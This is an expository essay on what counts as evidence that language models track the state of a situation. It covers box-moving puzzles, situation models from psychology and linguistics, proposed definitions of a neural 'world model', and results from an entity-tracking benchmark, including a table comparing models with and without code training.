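# What counts as evidence that a language model keeps an internal representation of a situation

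## What it means to keep track of a situation

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Such models often answer correctly when asked where a character in a story has gone, who now holds an object, or what value a variable has after ten lines of code. Researchers disagree about how the network produces these answers. Some think it builds an internal state that represents the people and things in the text, their properties and their relations, and updates that state as they change. This state is a *situation representation*, which many authors call a "world model" or a "situation model". Others think that regularities of wording explain most of the success. A third possibility is that a network might work out an answer from the earlier text without having represented the situation beforehand.

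A small puzzle makes the problem concrete:

> Box A contains the key and the cup. Box B contains the coin. Box C is empty. Move the cup from Box A to Box C. Move the coin from Box B to Box A. Tip everything in Box A into Box C. Move the cup from Box C to Box B. What does Box C contain?

Someone with a pencil can solve it by writing one line per sentence.

| After this event | Box A | Box B | Box C |
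|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key, cup | coin | empty |
| Cup goes from A to C | key | coin | cup |
| Coin goes from B to A | key, coin | empty | cup |
| Everything in A goes into C | empty | empty | cup, key, coin |
| Cup goes from C to B | empty | cup | key, coin |

Box C ends up with the key and the coin. Only the pairing of objects with boxes changes. Each of the four moves is an *update*, an event that changes the state of some entity, and *entity tracking* means giving the current state after such events. The tipping sentence is the hard one because it names no object, so its effect depends on what Box A held at that moment. The key is not mentioned after the opening line, and no sentence mentions the key and Box C together.

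That matters because many puzzles of this kind yield to a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right answer without any tracking. Repeating the opening description gives "nothing" for Box C. Naming the object that last appeared in a sentence with Box C gives "the cup". Both are wrong here, so the puzzle is a *non-trivial item*, and a right answer to it is some evidence of tracking. (A widely used benchmark consists of box puzzles much like this one.)

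A solver could also legitimately get the answer without the pencil method, by ignoring everything until the question arrives and then working backwards. The last move takes the cup out of Box C. Before that, the contents of Box A went into Box C. Box A held the key from the start and the coin from the second move. This *on-demand computation* gives the same answer as the table, but the solver never has to write the middle rows. It also yields only a *local state*, the contents of the box in the question, whereas the table gives the *global state*, the contents of every box.

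### Situation models in psychology

The idea that a reader builds something like the table is older than language models. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) write in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that reading produced a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed that, one by Philip Johnson-Laird on "mental models" and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch on "situation models". Van Dijk and Kintsch kept the representation of the text and added a second one, which they defined, in a passage that Gernsbacher quotes, as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. From the start, their proposal included updating this second representation.

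A 1972 experiment shows why psychologists proposed the second representation. John Bransford and colleagues had people listen to a sentence about three turtles resting on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Many of these listeners later wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Listeners who had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake. The same pronoun changed in both cases, but the new version described the same situation only when the turtles were on the log, since a fish that swims under them there also swims under the log. Zwaan and Radvansky argue that the errors make sense if people had stored the layout and consulted it when they tried to recognise the sentence.

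*The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) reports an experiment in which Johnson-Laird and Kannan Mani tried to separate the two kinds of memory directly. Twenty people heard descriptions of table settings, with statements such as "the spoon is to the left of the knife" and "the plate is to the right of the knife." Half the descriptions fit only one layout. In the other half, a one-word change ("the plate is to the right of the *spoon*") allowed two layouts. After eight trials, the participants took a surprise memory test in which they ranked four descriptions by their resemblance to the one they had heard. One was the original, one was new but followed from the layout, and two had a different meaning.

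When the description allowed only one layout, people ranked both of the fitting descriptions above the two wrong ones on 88% of trials, against 58% when the layout was ambiguous. But they remembered the exact wording better when the layout was ambiguous, ranking the original above the merely inferable description on 88% of trials, against 68% for single layouts. Johnson-Laird concluded that people build a model when they can, losing the wording in the process, and rely on something close to the wording when the description leaves the layout open.

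The result is less secure than it looks, because three later experiments failed to reproduce the crossover. They suggested a rival explanation, that people may remember the steps they took to build a mental model rather than the finished model. So the question of whether a state is stored or reconstructed arose for human readers too, and psychologists had only answers, errors and response times to settle it with.

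Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate what a situation model requires of a reader with a story that begins with Peter taking the elevator to the fifth floor to talk to his professor. At the first sentence, the reader sets up a mental stand-in for Peter and places him in a building at some past time. At the second, the reader has to link "he" to that stand-in, add one for the professor, and give Peter a goal. Since nothing signals a change of time or place, the reader keeps both the same. Zwaan and Radvansky call incorporating each new clause into the existing model "updating". This is a broader use of the word than the one for the boxes, because the new clause need not change anything that was true before.

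In one account, a reader may have to follow five dimensions of a situation: time, space, causation, intention, and the people and objects involved. For time, usually only the most recent event stays relevant, but for intention, a goal from much earlier may still matter, and the reader must remember it until the character achieves it. Box puzzles mostly test location, so success on them doesn't show whether a model tracks the other dimensions.

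### Discourse referents in linguistics

Linguists reached a similar picture by studying pronouns. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen asked what a machine would need in order to read a text, store its content and answer questions about it. He said it would need at least a file with a record for each individual in the text, whether person, object or event, containing whatever the text had established about that individual. The machine must therefore recognise when a new individual is introduced, which is difficult because a phrase like "a car" does not always introduce one. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", because only the affirmative sentence sets up what Karttunen called a *discourse referent*, something that a later pronoun or definite phrase can pick out.

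These examples work the same way with unicorns as with cars, so opening a record doesn't depend on whether the thing exists. It does depend on the verb. "John managed to find an apartment" opens a record for the apartment, but "John wants to catch a fish" normally doesn't open one for the fish. If Bill says he saw a lion on the street, there is a lion in the world Bill describes but perhaps not in the narrator's, and the machine must keep the two worlds separate.

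In the early 1980s, Irene Heim based a theory of meaning on the metaphor of a file. Zeevat explains in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* that the metaphor comes from historical research, where a scholar keeps one card per topic and adds new findings and cross-references to it. In Heim's version, an indefinite phrase ("a farmer") starts a new card and a definite one ("the farmer", "he") adds to an old card. Fraurud (1990) used a corpus study in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse* to argue that phrases in real prose don't divide so cleanly.

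Hans Kamp independently developed a very similar theory, with a notation that makes the bookkeeping explicit. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007), the sentence "A farmer chased a donkey" produces the structure

[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

with the discourse referents before the colon and the conditions on them after it. The next sentence, "He caught it", brings in two referents that still lack an antecedent, v and w, with the condition caught(v, w). The hearer merges the two structures and sets v = x and w = y, which leaves

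[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(x, y)].

Negation creates a sub-structure with its own referents, and expressions outside the sub-structure cannot refer back to them. The theory uses this to explain why "it" cannot refer back to "a car" after "Bill doesn't have a car."

In these examples every sentence adds information and none overturns what came before, but with the boxes, later sentences can make earlier ones outdated. A file that only accumulated entries would list the cup in Box A, in Box C and in Box B, so the reader must either delete the old entry or mark each one with a time and treat the latest as current. Andreas (2024) emphasizes this kind of change in *Language Models as World Models*, where he applies the linguists' picture to neural networks. He describes a sentence as specifying a change to a graph of objects, properties and relations. If Janet has a toy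 top and we then read "she gave it to him", Jack now has it and Janet does not, though no sentence states either fact. Andreas acknowledges that a language model has only lists of numbers and no place to put such a graph. The open question is whether something that serves the same function is implicit in those numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this debate are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from other tokens, and each head gives some tokens more weight than others. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the token's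 vector, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. All the numbers the network computes along the way are called *activations*.

In models that generate text from left to right, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The tipping sentence therefore can't change the vectors at the word "key" in the puzzle's opening line. If the network represents the key's new location at all, it has to do so at later tokens. Some older models have a separate encoder that processes the whole input in both directions. In those models, as Andreas points out, the first mention of an object can carry information about its final state, so findings from one design may not apply to the other.

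The attention heads also make a transformer read very differently from a person. According to Graesser and Zwaan's summary of the evidence, people usually keep the exact wording of only the latest clause. Richter and Singer (2017) contrast this rapid decay with the durability of situation models. They cite a result about stories that compare the ages of animals. After reading that the hawk was older than the wolf, along with the story's other comparisons, people confirm "The bear was older than the wolf" faster and more accurately than the comparisons they actually read. Readers seem to consult an ordering they have built, in which the bear and the wolf are further apart than the animals in those comparisons.

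If a person answers a question about page one after reading page ten, we can reasonably infer that they remembered some summary of page one. We can't infer this for a transformer, because its attention heads can still access every earlier token as long as the text fits in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The model can therefore answer without carrying a summary forward. It may still build one, but a correct answer doesn't show that it did.

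### Four claims

"The model tracks the situation" can mean at least four things, and they commit a person to more and more about the inside of the network:

1. The model answers questions about the situation correctly.
2. The state of the situation is *decodable*: a *probe*, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can read it from the model's activations.
3. The model uses that information when it produces its answer.
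4. The model keeps the state up to date while it reads, before anyone has asked.

Much of the dispute over world models in language models comes from people taking evidence for one of these as evidence for another. For example, some people conclude from a successful probe that a model reasons with a representation of the world, or from a model's self-contradiction that it has no such representation. Both conclusions need further argument.

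In the box example, the answer "the key and the coin" could come from a maintained state, from on-demand computation, or from a shortcut nobody has thought of. If a probe can read from the activations after the tipping sentence that the key is in Box C, that rules out some of these possibilities, but it shows only that the information can be extracted, and the network might never use it. A powerful enough probe might even compute the key's location itself from traces of the earlier words, which is why Andreas insists on very simple probes.

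Andreas describes cases in which a probe recovers the right fact but the model gives the wrong answer. For example, a model may encode that Sting is not a police officer but answer "yes" when asked whether he is one. For some other relations, such as who runs a company, models answer correctly, but a linear approximation of their computation does not reproduce the answers. These examples concern general knowledge rather than the changing state of a story, but for stories too, a wrong answer or a failed linear readout does not prove that the information is missing.

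To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to interfere with it. In a *causal intervention*, the experimenter changes the activations during processing, for instance so that they encode the key as still in Box A, and checks whether the model now answers that Box C contains only the coin. If it does, the altered activations affect the answer in the way we would expect if they encoded the claimed representation. But if the intervention works only at the tokens of the question, the network may have worked out the contents of Box C at that point and used the result immediately, without keeping a running record.

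Evidence that a model keeps a running record has to come from its activations between one update and the next, before any question about the situation. Andreas gives a reason to expect such a record. Writers of instructions don't normally ask anyone to empty an empty box, so a model that has the current contents available will predict the next instruction better, even if no question about them follows. This is a decent argument that the state is useful at every step. It is a weaker argument that the model stores the state, because the model could work it out again from the earlier text each time it predicts a word.

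Continuous tracking is a demanding standard for people too. Zwaan and Radvansky reviewed fifteen years of experiments and found no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of where things are in a story, although readers could do so when asked.

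## Conditions proposed for saying that a network represents a state

Arguments about whether language models have "world models" often remain unresolved because people use the term in different senses. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition that experimenters can test. It covers only the current state of a world, which makes it a good match for a situation representation. Many researchers also expect a world model to simulate what would happen if someone moved an object, but a network can satisfy this definition without being able to do that.

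### The basic definition

The definition starts from a *world* W, which can be anything that has a state. A process α turns a state w of the world into an *observation* α(w), such as a photograph or a description, which is the network's only input. We can split the network's computation into two parts at any layer. The first part, f₁, produces an internal state z from the input, and the second part, f₂, produces the output from z. In a transformer, z consists of the activations of all the tokens at the chosen layer.

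A world model M is a simplified description of the world that we can reach by two routes. A function φ gives it directly from the world, and a function g gives it from the network's internal state. The two routes have to agree for every state w:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The box puzzle fills in the parts like this:

| Part of the definition | In the box puzzle |
|---|---|
| World, W | the three boxes, their contents and the moves |
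| Observation, α | someone describes the events in English |
| Input, X | the tokens of the puzzle |
| Internal state, Z | the activations of all tokens at one layer |
| Output, Y | a probability for every possible next token |
| World model, M | a list that gives the current box of each object |
| φ | looking into the boxes |
| g | a probe that reads the list from the activations |

Both φ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, we could pick one at random and call its output the world model. A complicated g might also carry out the puzzle's moves itself. Li and colleagues therefore fix the permitted functions in advance, for instance by allowing only linear ones for g. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of most worlds. They suggest functions that a person can understand and a human labeller can compute, and they admit that this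 is vague.

So far, the definition requires only that the state be decodable. The remaining conditions exclude cases in which decodability is uninteresting.

### Learned and emergent

A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. Models of real-world facts can easily fail this condition. For example, researchers have found linear maps of where places are in language models' activations, but Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. We would therefore need more evidence to conclude that the network learned the map.

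In the box puzzle, the opening description also fails, because a linear function of the words can find the key when the text says "Box A contains the key" and nothing has moved. Tipping one box into another can make this impossible. Suppose the key starts in Box A or Box B, and someone then tips Box A or Box B into Box C. The key ends up in Box C exactly when the two letters match. A linear function adds up a weight for each letter and compares the total with a threshold. To get all four cases right, both matching pairs would have to exceed the threshold and both mismatched pairs would have to fall short of it. But the two matching pairs contain the same four weights as the two mismatched pairs, so their combined totals are equal and can't be both above and below twice the threshold.

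If a linear probe on the activations works, the earlier layers must have combined the two letters. They might have done so by accident, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random nonlinear mixture of the words could make the match readable. To control for this, Li and colleagues recommend passing the same inputs through a random function and training a probe on the result, a method adapted from Hewitt and Liang's earlier work on probes. If that probe fails, the trained layers are probably doing something nontrivial.

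The *emergent* condition deals with the other end of the network. If the task is to output the state, then finding the state inside the network is no surprise, so an emergent world model must not be readable from the output by a simple function. (Many people use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

In the box puzzle, evidence of a global state meets this condition more easily than evidence of a local state. When the model is about to answer "What does Box C contain?", its output should give high probability to "key" or "coin". We can therefore more or less read the contents of Box C from the output, so we learn little by finding them in the last layers. From the low probability of "cup", we can infer only that the cup isn't in Box C. Finding with a probe that the cup is in Box B is more interesting, because the model doesn't need that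 information to answer the question.

### Causal, causally complete and local

A learned and emergent world model might still have no effect on what the network does. Li and colleagues describe an internal state with two parts, one containing the world model and the other containing everything the rest of the network uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives a more concrete case, based on a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A capable probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of the game during its own training, and compute the board position itself.

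For a *causal* world model, we choose some aspect of the output, such as which objects the answer names, and require that the world model predict it. If h extracts that aspect and φ₂ predicts it from the model, the condition is

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The chosen aspect must also vary, since otherwise any model would predict it. In the box puzzle, φ₂ just looks up which objects the list assigns to Box C.

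This equation can hold for every puzzle even if the network does not use the activations that the probe reads. If the network always answers correctly and the probe always reads the state correctly, both sides equal the true contents of Box C. Li and colleagues therefore suggest changing the activations by hand to test the equation on internal states that no ordinary input produces. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text.

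A *causally complete* world model determines the entire output. The list of boxes isn't causally complete, because it doesn't determine whether the answer will be "the key and the coin" or "the coin and the key". Li and colleagues think completeness may be achievable for networks trained on small synthetic tasks, such as addition with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but they don't expect anyone to find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

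Finally, a *local* world model operates only for some states of the world. A model might represent the contents of boxes in short puzzles but not the locations of characters in a novel. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. This seems a sensible default, so extending a finding about boxes to stories would require a separate argument.

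None of these conditions specifies when the network must represent the state. A model that works out the state only at the question's tokens could satisfy all of them, so we would have to apply them to a puzzle cut off between two moves to test whether the model keeps a running record.

### Partial success

Real networks almost never satisfy such equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept approximations. They think a probe that is far from perfect but significantly better than chance can reasonably count as evidence that a network has learned more than superficial statistics. The remaining errors are compatible with a network that combines a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. The Othello network seems to do this, since later investigators found that it uses brittle heuristics as well as a representation of the board. On this view, a network that roughly meets the conditions has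 a world model that explains part of its behaviour.

The proposed conditions don't specify how close an approximation must be, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a network "has" a world model. The useful result of an experiment is therefore how much of the network's behaviour the representation accounts for, and on which inputs.

### Harding on information, use and error

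*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three widely accepted conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for neural networks. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

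A probe tests the first condition, and Harding treats its success as a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the state. If the key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, our uncertainty about its location is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe's average loss on unseen puzzles, measured in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If the loss is 0.3 bits, the activations therefore carry at least 1.28 bits of information about the key's location.

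To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter erases it and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. When asked where the key is, the model should then split its probability between the boxes. If it answers "in the drawer", the experimenter has probably damaged something else. In Harding's example, the experimenter erases information about whether a subject is singular. If the model then splits its probability between "is" and "are", that supports the claim that it uses the information, but a switch from "is" to "was" doesn't, even if the model performs worse.

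Such an erasure is hard to achieve because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations. The change has to make every plausible probe for the key's location fail while leaving probes for other properties undisturbed, and no experiment can test every such probe. Harding suggests training several probes as a sample, choosing a list of other properties to monitor, and comparing the change with random changes of the same size. An experiment provides stronger evidence the closer it comes to the ideal.

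The third condition has no counterpart in Li and colleagues' definition. Suppose a model's answer wrongly places the key in Box A. Its activations may encode Box A, they may encode the correct location, Box C, and a later step may go wrong, or they may encode no location. Harding's test is to change the activations so that they encode the correct box. If the answer then becomes correct, the model had misrepresented the key's location. Some errors are therefore evidence for a representation, but identifying them requires an intervention. Under Li and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a wrong state inside the network makes the basic equation fail, although the causal equation can still hold because the wrong state predicts the wrong answer.

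*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. The second objection has some force for the boxes. We would like to know whether the model uses the same activations to answer "What does Box C contain?", to answer "Where is the key?" and to predict the next move. If it uses them for only one of these, "the model represents the situation" describes the finding too broadly.

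### Chalmers on information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two factors that theories appeal to in explaining what an internal state represents: information, which concerns what causes the state, and use, which concerns what the state causes. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore now appeal to both. Chalmers holds that any adequate theory must also allow for the possibility of error, but he does not treat this as a third factor that determines what a state represents.

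The distinction between information and use helps in interpreting experiments, because each method mainly tests for one of them. Probing tests for information. *Causal tracing* tests for use: researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restore the original ones layer by layer to see which of them bring back the answer "Paris". Researchers have also edited the layers they found this way so that the model places the tower in Rome. The edited model then advises people to fly to Rome to see it, but as Chalmers notes, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". An intervention on the key might similarly change the answer about what Box C contains but not the answer about where the key is, so experimenters should ask both questions.

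Chalmers also asks what *attitude* a system has to what it represents. Believing that a door is locked differs from wanting it locked or supposing so for the sake of argument. A probe might give the same reading for "Mary hopes the key is in Box C" as for "The key is in Box C." Such a probe has detected an association between the key and the box, but not a record of the situation. Plain box puzzles contain no hopes or suppositions, so they can't show whether a probe distinguishes these from facts.

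### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They look for something that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four standards, all of which come in degrees:

- **Accuracy**: the state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
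- **Coherence**: it obeys logic and doesn't depend on phrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict.
- **Uniformity**: one way of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use**: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein equate accuracy with Harding's information condition and regard her third condition as redundant, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. They add coherence and uniformity, and their experiments show why these matter. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model regarded a statement as true, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped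 from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not on the negated ones.

A probe for the boxes could fail in the same way. It might classify "the key is in Box C" correctly because it detects an association between the key and Box C, and then produce the same output for "the key is not in Box C". It is easy to test the probe on negations and paraphrases.

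The uniformity condition is in tension with the local world models that Li and colleagues expect to find. If a model encodes the contents of boxes in one way and the locations of people in another, Li and colleagues can credit it with two local world models, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein would count the difference against a single belief-like representation. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that their standard is partly pragmatic, because researchers can't do much with a representation if they have to search for it again in every domain. For situation representations, the weaker requirement seems right, because a model can keep track of a key and a detective without encoding them in the same way.

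The proposals overlap as follows.

| Condition | Li and colleagues | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations carry the state | simple map | information | accuracy | information |
| Input doesn't already give it | learned | – | – | – |
| Output doesn't force it | emergent | – | – | – |
| Network uses it | causal | use | use | use |
| State can be wrong | – | misrepresentation | follows from the rest | any adequate theory allows it |
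| Related statements agree | – | – | coherence | – |
| Same code across subjects | no, may be local | no, relative to a task | uniformity | – |

Goldstein and Levinstein survey an even longer list of conditions. Besides information and causal effects, they consider whether a system reasons with its representations in familiar ways, whether the representations mirror the structure of what they represent, and whether something like natural selection produced them. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein ask how a model's beliefs should change as it reads, but leave the question open.

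### Whether behaviour alone can settle the matter

All these proposals rely on evidence from inside the network. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who belong to an older tradition, thought that we could work out what someone believes from behaviour alone, as we do with other people all the time.

The best recent argument for applying this to machines is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025). According to the theorem, any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that takes only the agent's *policy* (what it does in each situation for each goal) and returns an approximation of how the environment responds to actions. The approximation improves as the agent gets better or handles more complex goals. The theorem allows for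 chance in the environment, but it assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions.

This argument implies that if a language model could plan moves toward any arrangement of objects in the boxes, its choices would contain all the information needed to predict the effect of each move. We could draw this conclusion without examining the model's activations, but it concerns the information in the policy as a whole. It doesn't tell us whether any internal state represents where the key is now.

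Li and colleagues deny that perfect accuracy shows a world model. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and it seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. They add that people in these debates usually ask how a system works because they want to know whether its performance will carry over to new cases.

A defender of behavioural tests can reply that the table is only possible because tic-tac-toe is tiny. A puzzle about moving three objects between three boxes has 27 opening arrangements and six possible moves at each step. This gives about 35,000 puzzles with four moves, which would fit easily in a table, but about 100 quadrillion with twenty moves. A solver that gets a random sample of the long puzzles right is not looking up the answers. Freeborn (2026) makes a similar point in *A Model of Understanding in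 Deep Learning Systems*, where he treats memorisation as a matter of degree. A memorised table grows with the number of cases, whereas a rule that captures the pattern stays short.

I think this reply succeeds against the lookup table. It doesn't distinguish a stored state from on-demand computation, since both give the same answers however long the puzzle is.

Herrmann and Levinstein give further reasons not to rely on behaviour when studying language models. We can test a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also said in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to support much interpretation, which is less convincing now that people use models as agents. They are still right that it would be odd to ignore a network's activations, because researchers with access to the network can read and alter every one of them,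 which nobody can do with a brain.

### How far a finding reaches

An experiment tests at most a few thousand puzzles, but "the model represents the situation" sounds like a claim about all such puzzles and perhaps about stories too. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that knowing the mechanism can justify claims about untested cases, but only cases of the kind the mechanism handles.

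In the main example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for searching it. We can prove that the procedure finds a shortest route between any two connected places, so we don't need to test every pair. Both systems then receive reports about which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different environment. One records them in a new map, but the other can't. No question about the old map would have revealed this difference.

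Wu separates several achievements that people often treat as one: recognising a thing when it is presented in different ways, applying a structure one already has, learning a new structure from a full description, learning one from examples, and retaining what one has learned. When the Othello network uses its board representation, it is applying a structure it already has, which doesn't show that it could infer the rules of another game.

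In the boxes example, suppose researchers established that a model stores a location for each object and overwrites it at each move. We could then expect correct answers for untested orders of moves. We couldn't assume the same if a puzzle introduced a new verb, "to zorb", for swapping the contents of two boxes. The model might answer correctly when given a definition but fail when it had to infer the meaning from examples. Mechanisms in neural networks are also usually approximate, and Wu holds that approximate mechanisms support only fallible predictions over a specified range of inputs.

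Freeborn offers a way to test the limits of that range. A system that *systematically understands* some property contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, has stable links between the model and its target, and can derive predictions from the model. The test is to change things that shouldn't matter and see whether the predictions stay the same. In the box example, we might rename Box A, replace the key with a ring, or reverse two moves that don't affect each other. Freeborn expects deep learning systems to pass such tests in some cases but not others, because their competence consists of many locally reliable fragments, and calls this view the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*.

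The account is stricter than the others about probes. A probe that researchers train afterwards may show that a network carries information, but since the probe isn't part of the working system, its success doesn't show that the system itself can derive anything. Freeborn also doesn't apply the account to large language models, because that raises two questions that need different evidence: whether the model understands the language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. In a box puzzle, we can at least vary the wording and the situation separately, by rewording the moves without changing their effects, or by keeping the wording and changing which box someone tips.

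## Question-and-answer tests of entity tracking

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the widely used benchmark of box puzzles. They had found that simple rules could answer most of the items in an earlier probing study, and they wanted a test that such rules would fail. They proposed four requirements, each of which blocks a shortcut:

1. The states in the test should not be ones that are common in training text. Eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model could answer a question about a recipe without following the recipe. It can't guess in this way which box contains the brain.
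2. No word or phrase should reveal the state by itself. If someone drains a beaker, it is empty whatever it held before. The basic version of the benchmark therefore has no instruction that empties a box outright.
3. If the model sees worked examples or trains on the task, this material should share few words with the test. Otherwise, the model could learn which words go with which answers.
4. The model should not be able to copy the answer to an earlier puzzle and swap in new names. Kim and Schuster made sure that no opening description in the test matched one from the training data in everything but the names of the objects.

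Each scenario has seven boxes with up to three objects each. A program picks the objects from a list of 100 nouns, then generates twelve updates, choosing each at random from those possible at that point. An update puts new objects into a box, removes objects from a box, or moves objects between two boxes. The test includes a question about every box at the start and after every update, for 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer is correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

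In one example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. One update moves the glass to Box 4, another moves a guitar from Box 2 to Box 6, and three others affect only other boxes. The right answer for Box 6 is the guitar and the knife.

An update affects at most two of the seven boxes, so many boxes still hold what they held at the start, and a model can answer questions about them by repeating the opening description. Kim and Schuster therefore report separate results for boxes whose contents have changed and boxes whose contents match the opening description, and split each group by the number of updates that affected the box. The questions about changed boxes are the benchmark's non-trivial items for now, but someone may later find another shortcut that works on them.

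For comparison, Kim and Schuster scored a program that chooses up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. A model's score must beat this baseline to be evidence of anything more than an association between boxes and objects.

### The first results

The 2023 experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model saw two worked examples and then a new puzzle. Two versions of Flan-T5, with 250 million and 3 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), mostly repeated the opening description, so they did well on boxes whose contents had not changed and scored close to zero on the rest.

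OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci, with 175 billion parameters, mostly did the same, but less reliably. Its accuracy fell steeply with more updates when a box had returned to its original contents, for example because someone added a bell and later removed it. Only text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the random baseline on changed boxes. Its accuracy also fell with more updates, but after seven updates it still listed the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases.

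The GPT models had to list the contents of all seven boxes in one answer, and they did worse when asked about a single box. A model that has already written down the contents of six boxes may be able to use that list to describe the seventh. If so, some of the global state is in the text and not only in the activations.

Kim and Schuster then varied the wording. In the new worked examples, someone picks up a ladybug in Container G and places it into Container C, whereas the test puzzles still involve moving ordinary objects between boxes. The two sets of phrases and object names share only "the" and "into". text-davinci-003 lost a little accuracy on boxes with more than two updates. It also did only slightly worse with no examples, so it wasn't learning the task from the examples.

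Two more variants make the effect of an instruction depend on what came before. One adds an instruction to move the contents of one box to another, like the tipping sentence in the puzzle with the key and the cup. The other includes objects such as a big brain and a small brain, but drops the adjective whenever a box contains only one brain, so the model must work out which brain the instruction refers to. text-davinci-003 beat the baseline on both variants, but its advantage quickly disappeared as updates accumulated.

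Moving all the contents of a box weakens the variant somewhat, because the first box ends up empty whatever it held. A question about that box therefore fails the second requirement, and only a question about the box that receives the objects tests tracking.

GPT-4 did much better than text-davinci-003 on the basic puzzles and both context-dependent variants, though its performance also fell with more updates. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found a similar difference between generations on three other tasks. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track the state, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while older models started well but often failed after a certain number of steps.

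Kim and Schuster also trained a smaller model, T5, directly on the puzzles. It became nearly perfect at new puzzles of the same kind. The same network without its earlier training on text almost always answered that the box was empty, so T5 needed that earlier training to succeed. When the training puzzles had at most two updates, T5 still solved more than 45% of the puzzles with more updates. But when the training puzzles also differed from the test puzzles in wording, it no longer beat the random baseline. This result is hard to reconcile with a general ability to track entities, which should not depend on wording.

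### Training on code

All the GPT-3.5 models in the study had been trained on large amounts of code, and all outperformed the GPT-3 models. One of them had not been trained on human feedback, which made code the more likely explanation. Kim and Schuster speculated that training on code encourages entity tracking more than training on ordinary text does, because writing a correct program requires knowing the current values of its variables.

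OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained these models, so Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) repeated the comparison with open models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. They looked for pairs made up of an existing model and a version of it that developers had trained further on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of updates that affected the box.

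| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 98 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
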